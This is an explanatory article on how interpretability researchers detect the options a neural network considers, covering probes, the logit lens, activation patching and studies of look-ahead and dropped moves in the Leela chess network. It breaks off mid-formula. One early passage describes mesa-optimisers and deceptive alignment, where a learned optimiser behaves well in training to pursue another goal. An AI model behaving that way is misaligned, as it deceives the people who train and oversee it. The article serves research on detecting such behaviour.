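# Tracking the options a neural network considers during multistep decisions

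## What it means for a network to consider an option, and how this is measured

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list produced by the layer before it. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies what these activations represent and what the network does with them. Some of this research looks at multistep decisions, such as choosing a chess move whose benefit appears only two moves later, or writing a line of verse that has to end on a rhyme. In such cases, researchers have sometimes recovered from the activations a move or word that the network had not yet produced, and occasionally one that it never produced.

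A candidate option is an action, word or plan that a network could still choose at a given step, whether or not it does. The term "consider" is loose and can refer to quite different procedures.

### One junction, three procedures

Suppose a network is steering a figure through a maze and reaches a junction. The left corridor heads straight toward the goal, but a wall blocks it after three squares. The right corridor starts in the wrong direction but eventually reaches the goal. Suppose researchers can also read from the network's activations, at four moments before the figure moves, how strongly it favours each first step on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

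| Procedure | Left, moments 1 to 4 | Right, moments 1 to 4 | What else the activations hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | Nothing about squares further on |
| Look-ahead along one line | 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | From moment 2, the squares of the left corridor up to the wall |
| Search | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | From moment 2, the squares of both corridors; at moment 3, a score for each (left −0.8, right +0.6) |

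A heuristic is a rule that picks an action from features of the present situation without working out the action's consequences. Here the rule is "take the corridor that points at the goal", and it sends the figure into the dead end. In the look-ahead row, the activations trace the left corridor as far as the wall, and the preference for left then drops sharply. The network chooses right because it is the only option left, without having traced that corridor to the goal. The search row is the only one in which the activations trace both corridors and carry a score for each.

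The readings for the first step barely differ between look-ahead and search, so a researcher who could decode only that step could not tell them apart. Behaviour is even less help, because both networks go right, and so would a network with a rule of thumb that happened to favour right, such as "prefer the wider corridor". At moment 1, the heuristic network's reading for right is 0.4, which someone could easily mistake for a second option under consideration.

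Real networks don't fit neatly into these rows. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run an open-ended search in a single pass. *Searching for Searching for Search*, an essay mostly written in 2022, argues that any search a network performs must itself be an approximation built out of heuristics. The distinction is still useful, and researchers do make it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) claimed that the network looks ahead along a single line of play, but said they had not tested whether it compares several.

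### Plans, search and learned optimisers

The most usable definitions come from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A plan, for them, is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if some simple model *m*, such as a logistic regression, meets two conditions:

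- Prediction: from the network's present activations zₜ and a hypothetical later state of the game sₖ, the model recovers the action aₖ that the network takes there, so that aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) with sufficient accuracy on average.
- Causality: when researchers alter zₜ, the plan changes in the way *m* predicts, so that the same relation goes on holding.

Search is a decision process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A network can therefore have a causally represented plan without searching, if it holds one plan at a time and keeps repairing it.

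The 2022 essay distinguishes searches over actions, intermediate points and outcomes. In the maze, a network might compare "left" with "right", compare the gaps that any route has to pass through, or work backwards from the goal to the junction. A researcher who looks only for rival first steps would miss most of a backward search, which reaches those steps only at the end. Some searches never hold two options at once. Gradient descent, for example, keeps a single candidate and repeatedly modifies it. The essay's definition had to be so broad to cover all these cases that its author called it useless for finding search in a network. The author suggested looking instead for smaller pieces, such as the options under consideration or a step that evaluates them.

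Researchers began looking for networks that consider options because of an argument about safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. But training might produce a network that also searches, and the objectives of these two optimisers may not match.

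Their example is a maze in which every door is red. A network trained to reach doors might instead learn to pursue red things, and nobody would notice until the network was tested with a blue door. They called a learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and they worried most about deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well in training as a means to some other end. In a footnote, they left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for this danger. They also expected it to be hard to judge whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser, because interpretability was limited and nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, have since claimed to have found a mesa-optimiser in a small Sokoban network.

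A list of the options a network is considering could narrow down its decision procedure, though it would not reveal its objective. If one option were to deceive someone or seize power, researchers might see it before the network acted. This is the practical hope in the 2022 essay, and it depends entirely on how good the readouts are.

### The measuring tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they multiply the activations by fitted weights and add a constant. High accuracy shows that the fact can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it or even worked it out. Neuroscientists call the mistake of assuming otherwise "decoding from the retina", a phrase that *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies to artificial networks. A powerful enough decoder can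 recover objects from the retina, though the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, anything a probe can read from a late layer could in principle be read from an earlier one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend simple probes and a control in which the same probe tries to learn random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success is weak evidence about the network. Failure is also weak evidence, since the probe may just be too weak to decode the fact.

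Many probes and much of the literature on language models report log odds. If *p* is a probability, the log odds are ln(p/(1−p)). The final reading of 0.9 for the right corridor corresponds to odds of nine to one, and ln 9 is about 2.2. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the difference between two logits is the log odds of one token against the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this unit because the contributions from different parts of a network roughly add up. Probabilities don't add this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A logit difference can still mislead, because it also grows when an experiment only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

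The logit lens passes intermediate activations through the network's output stage to see what the network would answer if it stopped at that layer. It needs no training and scores every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the model never writes, so it is an attractive way to look for rejected options. But it assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top answer in more than half the layers was often the input token. Their tuned lens addresses this by fitting a correction for each layer that brings its answer close to the final output. Because the correction is fitted to the final answer, it can hide an option that the network held for a few layers and then dropped. Neither lens shows that later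 layers use the information it displays.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output responds. In activation patching, they replace one activation with its value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of storing the activations for "The Louvre is in" and then running the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one stored activation pasted over the original. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Pasting an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Pasting in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, for example when either of two components is enough by itself, so that corrupting one changes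 nothing. Patching also traces only what differs between the two inputs, so it can't detect an option that both runs represent equally.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. It is a less precise test because it deletes everything the component carried at once, and zero may be a value the rest of the network never receives in normal operation. Other components can also compensate for the loss. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70 per cent of what the ablated component had contributed, so an ablation with little effect is weak evidence that the component was unused. A more precise version deletes only the part of the activations that lies along a probe's direction.

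Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the network towards a concept or option. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a push that is too weak may do nothing, while one that is too strong can cause random actions. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) don't count a result either way when the steered model writes nonsense. The effect of the chosen direction also needs to be compared with the effects of other directions. In the experiments of *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the text position where steering worked best responded to any direction, and only the size of the response was specific to the concept. Even a clean result shows that a representation can change the choice, but doesn't show that it normally does.

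Features are directions or learned units in activation space that respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers commonly find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. They then label an entry by checking which inputs activate it or which words it makes more likely. With this method, researchers don't have to decide beforehand which options to look for. However, the dictionary is an approximation. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that vary with the random seed used in training. The activations may also represent an option that has no feature of its own in the dictionary.

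### Four tests

With these tools, researchers can hold a claim that a network considers its options to four tests.

1. The option is decodable before the choice.
2. Options that the network goes on to reject are decodable too.
3. A signal of how good each option is accompanies it.
4. Changing the representation of an option changes the choice.

Existing methods for detecting planning mostly test whether a plan can be decoded early and whether it has a causal effect. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed for concepts relevant to a plan, watched the plan form and then intervened on it. Nainani and colleagues require that a feature promote a future word at an earlier position. Subtracting that feature must then remove the future word from the output and change both the next word and at least one word on the way. If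 the feature matters only just before the word appears, they call the behaviour improvisation. A network could meet all these criteria while holding a single plan. The definition of search also requires rejected options and their scores, which are much harder to find.

In the maze, the look-ahead network represents the left corridor, which it rejects, and the wall that rules it out. It has no comparable record of the right corridor, so it cannot compare two outcomes. The search network should satisfy all four tests. For the heuristic network, a probe may well decode "left" before the figure moves, because the layout of the junction already determines the answer. Early decodability is therefore weak evidence that a network considered an option, unless the probe outperforms one that uses only the input.

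A probe must also distinguish a rejected option from options the network never considered. If it gives the same faint reading for every corridor in the maze, it is detecting the maze's layout. Evaluation is also hard to measure, because the score may not be a separate quantity. The network might represent it by how strongly each option is active, as Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that their Sokoban network partly does. Researchers can test whether the score is separate by raising it for the left corridor, without changing the representation of the corridor's squares, and checking whether the figure goes left. Strengthening a rejected route is a better test of causal effect than strengthening the route the network was already going to take. If the representation affects the decision, the network should switch to the rejected route.

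A network that fails a test for search may still be searching. For example, it could keep modifying a single candidate, in which case there would be no competing candidates to decode at any one moment.

### Labels for options that never happened

A probe learns from labelled examples, and when it is meant to detect options, the labels usually come from what the system later did. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues labelled each square of the Sokoban board with the direction in which a box later moved from it, or with "no visit" if none did. Squares on a route that the network considered but rejected are therefore labelled "no visit", and the probe is trained to predict that no box will move along that route.

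Sometimes the probe predicts a route that the network ends up not taking, and these predictions are hard to interpret. In one level, the probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, but the box later went another way. Those predictions count as mistakes in the accuracy score. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as plausible alternatives and take them as some evidence that the network considers more than one plan. They may be right, but a good classifier will also output 0.4 for "right" whenever four in ten similar examples went right. That number describes the probe's uncertainty, and it would be the same if the network had never represented the right-hand route in any of those examples.

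Researchers can partly get around this by building problems with known alternatives, such as a level with two equally good paths, and taking the labels from the problem instead of the network's behaviour. This shows that information about the alternative is present, but the retina problem remains, because a map of the maze contains every corridor whether or not the network is considering it. Researchers can also use the logit lens or features, which don't need a label for each option. A third method is to suppress the network's preferred option and check whether it then chooses the one the probe ranked next. This is probably the most convincing check, provided the network still behaves sensibly afterwards.

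The scores a network gives its options are even harder to probe for. Researchers can label the left corridor with how well it turns out, but the network's own rating may differ, and anyone worried about learned optimisers needs to find that difference. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a more general form of this doubt, that probing has no obvious extension to goals unless researchers already have independent information about what the goals are. Probes for deception have the same problem, because when a model considers lying but tells the truth, its output contains no lie for researchers to label.

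## Future moves and rival lines in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The search program plays out possible continuations, while the network suggests which moves to try and estimates who will win from each position. Researchers switch off the search program to study what the network computes by itself. The network then processes a single position in one pass through its layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. A bot that plays this way, using a slightly smaller version of the network, has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

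Any look-ahead here has to happen inside the network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each one. Every layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which determines how much one square draws on the other. At the end, the network scores each possible move using only the activations on the square where the piece starts (the source) and the square where it lands (the target).

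This layout suggests where researchers might look. If the network is about to move a knight to g6, its last layer must hold the relevant information at the knight's current square and at g6. The network might likewise hold information about later moves at the squares those moves involve. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on this family of networks, reports features for tactics, such as forks and pins, that activate most strongly on the squares involved.

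The network is trained on games that an earlier Leela network played with the search program switched on. It learns to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*), and so to imitate the results of a search. It might do this by searching internally or by recognising the kinds of position in which searches favour a certain move. If the network gives each of two moves a probability of 50 per cent, this could simply mean that searches divided their visits in similar positions.

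### A search for whole positions

An earlier attempt to find planning in a chess network looked for complete board positions. The researchers used an AlphaZero-style model, the design that Leela's developers built on. They guessed that a network planning ahead would represent an imagined position in the same format as the real one. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the current board from an early layer and to reconstruct the board after the chosen move from the last layer before the outputs, then applied it to the layers in between.

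The method had worked on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. A network had to predict how many cells would be alive after two to four steps, and the decoder recovered grids whose correlation with the true ones ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. On the chess model, the decoder mostly produced the current board with a few pieces added or missing, apparently at random. Some layers yielded a board with a legal queen move, but not consistently.

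The researchers thought networks probably plan in a more abstract format than the one they use for their inputs. A chess network might represent an attack on the king, for example, without representing where every other piece would stand. They also accepted that the model might not be searching at all, and their result is consistent with both explanations.

### The target square of the third move

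*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner and colleagues, looked for information about a single future move on a single square. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

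The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. To remove puzzles that simple heuristics could solve, they discarded any in which a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10 per cent probability to one of the player's moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

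Activation patching needs a second board from which to copy activations. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept only the boards on which Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10 per cent and the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. From these they chose the board that changed the weak network's output least. The alteration therefore spoils the winning move for a reason that the weak network mostly fails to detect. This isolates whatever Leela has that the weak network lacks, which could be look-ahead or a larger stock of memorised patterns.

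The researchers then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In early layers, the altered square had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, the first move's target square had the largest effect, because the output stage reads the move from there. In middle layers, the third move's target square became unusually important. Overwriting it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and these two targets, the most damaging one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

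In the example, the network's preference for the knight move depends heavily on the information it has stored on h4. The conference version of the paper reports similar results for the network's estimated chance of winning, which it computes from the same layers.

### How the information reaches the first move

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one by one, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

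They set this one weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. It can't be the only route, since in most of the puzzles the log odds fell much less when they zeroed the weight.

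Other heads seem to work out the consequences of future moves. The researchers identified 22 heads whose attention patterns follow the legal moves of knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, rook heads could carry information from the rook's future square to the squares it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and blocked information flowing out of its destination square, except to the square the piece would come from. They used puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, so the network still had later moves to work out. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

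The researchers also trained a probe to read the third move's target square from the activations. It gives every square *y* the score

s(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c,

where h(y) is the list of activations on that square, t₁ is the first move's target, and U, V and c are fitted. The squares' probabilities come from these scores. The form copies the way an attention head compares two squares, and a second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece comes from. After layer 12, the probe picked the correct target square in 92 per cent of test puzzles. On a copy of the network with random parameters it managed only 15 per cent, so it was not solving the puzzles by itself. But the puzzles favour high accuracy, because Leela solves all of them and each has a nearly forced line.

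Sacrifices also affect the results. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. When Jenner and colleagues looked only at puzzles where the two squares differ, most of the effects were similar but weaker. In L12H12, however, the result reversed, with more damage from zeroing the 4,095 other weights than from zeroing the one that had seemed important. The clearest evidence for this mechanism therefore comes from sacrifices, and the head may do something else in other positions.

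The first tests used only puzzles that the network solves, because researchers need to know which line to look for, and a network that fails a puzzle could have followed any of many wrong lines. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the three tests on 8,648 puzzles that the network gets wrong. They found that it represents the correct line there too, with somewhat smaller causal effects. The findings are therefore less likely to be a by-product of selecting solved puzzles, although the researchers were still looking for the correct line.

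### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

All these experiments follow one line for three moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network to study longer lines and, later, positions with two good moves. He sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land, giving each new target square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. He found that the effect of overwriting a future move's target square depends on the pattern formed by that move and the two before it.

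| Pattern | What happens on the board | Effect of overwriting the last square |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | The three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | Weak |

The same ordering holds for the third and fifth moves. The fifth move's square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, whose last three moves follow the AAC pattern, but almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, whose last three follow ACC. In some five-move puzzles, L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. The ordering holds only partly for the seventh move.

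Cruz also claims that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence at that distance is weak. In the puzzle type he probed most closely, a probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and overwriting the square had a small effect. He thinks seven moves is near the network's limit.

A mechanism that works on moves 1 to 3 and again on moves 3 to 5 looks more like a reusable procedure than a list of memorised positions. But how well it works depends on which squares coincide and on how the line ends. L12H12 matters most when the line leads to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. Leela seems to follow lines using several specialised mechanisms, and no one has shown that they are parts of a single general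 mechanism.

### Two good moves at once

A network could pass the tests so far while following only one line. To find out whether Leela also represents a competing line, Cruz looked for puzzles with two nearly equal choices. He required Leela to assign a probability of at least 30 per cent to each of two first moves, and then at least 70 per cent to one reply and one follow-up in each line. The player's four target squares had to be different, and he excluded lines ending in checkmate because the network seems to handle them differently. Of just over four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

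Let A be the more likely line and B its rival. Cruz chose altered boards on which Leela rates both first moves much lower, then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, as before. Overwriting the activations at the destination square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move. Overwriting those at the square of B's third move often did so too, and the same was true with A and B swapped.

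The likely chain of events is this:

1. On the original board, the activations on B's third-move square support B's first move.
2. Cruz overwrites them with activations from a board on which B no longer works well.
3. Later layers carry the changed information to the square where B's first move lands, and the score of that move falls.
4. The output stage converts scores into probabilities that have to add up to 1, so the probability that B loses goes to the other moves, and mostly to A.

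The last step can have a large effect. Suppose that move A has a probability of 0.5, B has 0.4 and all other moves share 0.1. If B's logit falls by 1 and no other logit changes, B drops to about 0.20 and A rises to about 0.67. A's log odds rise by about 0.7, although its logit has not changed.

If overwriting the square only disrupted the network generally, A's rating would probably fall too. Instead it rises, even though the pasted activations come from a board on which A is a bad move. The information on that square must therefore affect B's rating more than A's, and it concerns a later move that B's first move only prepares. This is good evidence that Leela's rating of each alternative depends on the later moves it leads to.

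This result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines, because the output stage makes any two moves compete, even in a network that scores each one by a separate rule of thumb. To show that the comparison happens earlier, researchers would have to find that the state of line B changes A's score before the output stage. Cruz's study of head L12H12 is evidence against an earlier comparison. In these puzzles, the head carries information from A's third-move square to A's first-move square, and does the same for B, but carries no significant information between the lines.

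The samples are also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four types for which Cruz plots results. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one good line, which he attributes largely to the probability being split between two moves. Leela also gives B a probability of at least 30 per cent, so B is hardly a rejected option. These experiments therefore don't show whether the network also traces the consequences of moves to which it assigns a low probability, which are the moves a warning system would need to examine.

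### Separate pathways in a newer network

A larger Leela network, BT4, provides some support for Cruz's account of two lines running in parallel. BT4 also has 15 layers, but it has 191 million parameters, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated its layers with sparse features, including features for what the attention heads pass between squares. For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability.

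On average, the two lists shared 7 per cent of their combined features. That is far more than the 0.17 per cent expected from random lists, but most features still belonged to only one move. The overlap was 1.6 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.4 per cent when the choice was close. Removing a feature also affected later features on the same list much more than those on the rival's. When the network strongly preferred one move, the average change was 67 per cent on the same list and 1.8 per cent on the rival's. In deeper layers, the influential features became increasingly concentrated on the source and target squares of the chosen move. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

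In one example position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, behind a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. One feature in the network marks squares defended by an enemy rook, and in this position it is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, so that the network treated the pawn there as defended, lowered the probability of the queen move to 9.3 per cent. The probability of this move therefore depends on whether the opponent could take the queen back next. But this is a single position, and the consequence is only one move away.

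### Search or learned patterns

Leela seems to represent parts of more than one line, and its output stage favours the move with the highest score. It is much less certain whether those scores come from predicted outcomes, as they would in a search.

Searching through a line requires considering the opponent's replies, and the results for those moves are one reason to doubt that the network does this. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which overwriting a separate square for the opponent's second or fourth move had a significant direct effect, even though the network contains information about both moves, which his probes could read with high accuracy. The conference version of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* suggests two explanations that are compatible with search. The replies in these puzzles are usually obvious, and hiding the opponent's best reply should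 not make the network rate the player's move lower.

I would expect the second explanation to hold for a searching network too, since a line looks no worse when its best defence disappears.

A more telling test would use moves that fail only because of one strong reply. If the network searches, overwriting that reply's square should make it favor the losing move more.

A more basic objection is that Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves. One such pattern could be a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that must capture it and a rook that can then get to h4. A network that recognised this pattern would store information on h4 and carry it to g6, and overwriting h4 would lower the probability it gives the knight move. Cruz concedes that his results can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Testing unfamiliar positions should show the difference,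 because a general procedure would still work there and a stock of patterns might not.

One critic tested the look-ahead claim on composed chess problems, which tend to be stranger than positions from real games. Leela found the right first move in just over half of them. But in the mating problems it solved, its estimated chance of winning stayed around 40 per cent however long the mate was, compared with around 30 per cent in those it failed. A player who had seen the mate would be almost certain of winning. The test is not decisive, because the problems may be so hard that Leela often picks the right first move only because it looks natural. The Lichess puzzles were meant to exclude such lucky guesses, and in those puzzles the network's estimated chance of winning did depend on the square of the third move.

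Cruz's handmade positions are harder to reconcile with a general search. He looked for sacrifice puzzles in which two different first moves both force checkmate on the player's next turn, found none among the four million on Lichess, and constructed some himself. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. A search through the replies should find a mate this short whether or not similar positions had appeared in training. L12H12 also behaved differently in these positions, linking the third-move square of one line to the first-move square of the other.

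## Correct chess moves found in the middle layers and then dropped

When Leela misses a short forced mate, it may never have found the winning move, or it may have found the move and then dropped it. To distinguish these cases, Sandmann and colleagues read out the network's ranking of moves after every layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output.

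### Reading a ranking at every layer

The logit lens doesn't work on Leela without changes. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Both steps add their results to the existing activations. In many language models, nothing else changes this running total, so researchers can take it from any layer and pass it straight to the output stage. But Leela also rescales the total after every step, so activations that skipped the later rescalings would reach the output stage in the wrong form.

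To read moves from a middle layer, Sandmann and colleagues kept the later rescalings but zeroed out everything that the later attention and feed-forward steps would add. The output stage then turned the activations on all 64 squares into a probability for every legal move. Unlike a tuned lens, this method is not fitted to the final answer.

To check that the rankings made sense, the researchers ran chess games between players that each chose moves using a different layer's ranking. The layers are numbered 0 to 14. The player using the ranking from the raw input, before layer 0, had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. Rankings from the middle layers led to bad play, but it was far better than play based on the raw input, so those rankings contain some knowledge of chess.

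One puzzle shows how much the ranking of moves can change from layer to layer. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3, which allows a rook to give mate on h6. Before layer 0, the top move is a pointless queen move. From layer 0 to layer 5, various captures rank first. The knight sacrifice leads from layer 6 to layer 8 with at most 27 per cent, then loses first place to a queen check that gives away the queen. It leads again at layer 11, but the rook move to h6 overtakes it at layer 12 with 52 per cent. The sacrifice settles in first place only in the last two layers, ending on 88 per cent.

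Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the median entropy of the move probabilities stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. Entropy, defined as −Σ p ln p over the legal moves, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It would fall if later layers only concentrated probability on the moves already ranked highest. For example, going from an even choice between two moves to 90 per cent on one of them cuts entropy by about half.

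The order of the moves changed across the layers. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of moves in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. The typical correlation with the final ranking was slightly negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, when it rose sharply. This was also true when they counted only moves that had reached the top five at some layer, so the result doesn't come from changes in order among moves that always ranked low. In a small share of positions, the ranking settled early.

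### Forgotten puzzles

A puzzle is "forgotten" if the correct first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In the example below, Black can force mate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, rates every other move as losing. The table gives the probability of each of four moves, in per cent.

| Move | Before layer 0 | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
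|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 0.5 | 45.7 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes h2 | 0.5 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The correct move has the highest probability after every layer from 0 to 13, but the network then retreats its queen to c8, a move that had almost no probability until layer 13.

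Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones using filters like those of the original look-ahead study. They also required Leela to give more than 50 per cent to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line after the first step. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one (not a forcing check or capture). Because the filters favour sacrifices, an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles gives a better comparison. In that set, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones.

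In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The researchers got these estimates by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so they do not show that this information was available to the network when it chose. On the original position in forgotten puzzles, its estimate averaged 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent in solved puzzles. After the correct move, the average rose to 75.6 per cent. In the queen example, the estimate rose from 1.4 to 99.8 per cent.

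Leela rates the good position highly when given it as input, but there is little sign that this evaluation was available while it was choosing a move. Its low estimate for the puzzle position is consistent with the moves it was going to play. More than half of the remaining winning chance came from the small probability it gave the correct move.

### Whether look-ahead still worked

The correct move might have led in the middle layers simply because it was a capture. Queen takes f1 already has 45.7 per cent after layer 0, when the network can hardly have worked out a mate, and the other captures also score well there. Early layers favour captures and many of the solutions are captures, so this preference probably explains why the correct move led briefly in some of the forgotten puzzles.

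Repeating the tests from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* helps separate these cases. Sandmann and colleagues overwrote the third move's target square in the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching. In 85.9 per cent of them, this lowered the correct move's log odds by more than the 95th percentile for random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent in solved ones. In the queen example, zeroing the L12H12 weight that links the third move's square to the first move's lowered the correct move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

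These results show that look-ahead contributes to the correct move's rating, but not that it put the move in first place. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Zeroing both the L12H12 weight and the matching weight in L13H3, a head that Cruz had identified, removed it in 44.4 per cent. These figures are lower bounds because information can take other routes, but for more than half of these puzzles nobody has shown that the correct move ranked first because of look-ahead.

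In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct answer survived the attention step of the last layer, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it. That step cannot move information between squares, so it can only re-rank moves using information that earlier steps had already brought to each square.

### Steering against safe play

Since Leela tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. Such a preference would be useful in most games and harmful in the unusual positions that make good puzzles. To measure it, they took scores for features such as king safety from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand. For a concept *c* and layer ℓ, they calculated

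Δc(ℓ) = Σₘ πℓ(m) · [c(sₘ) − c(s)],

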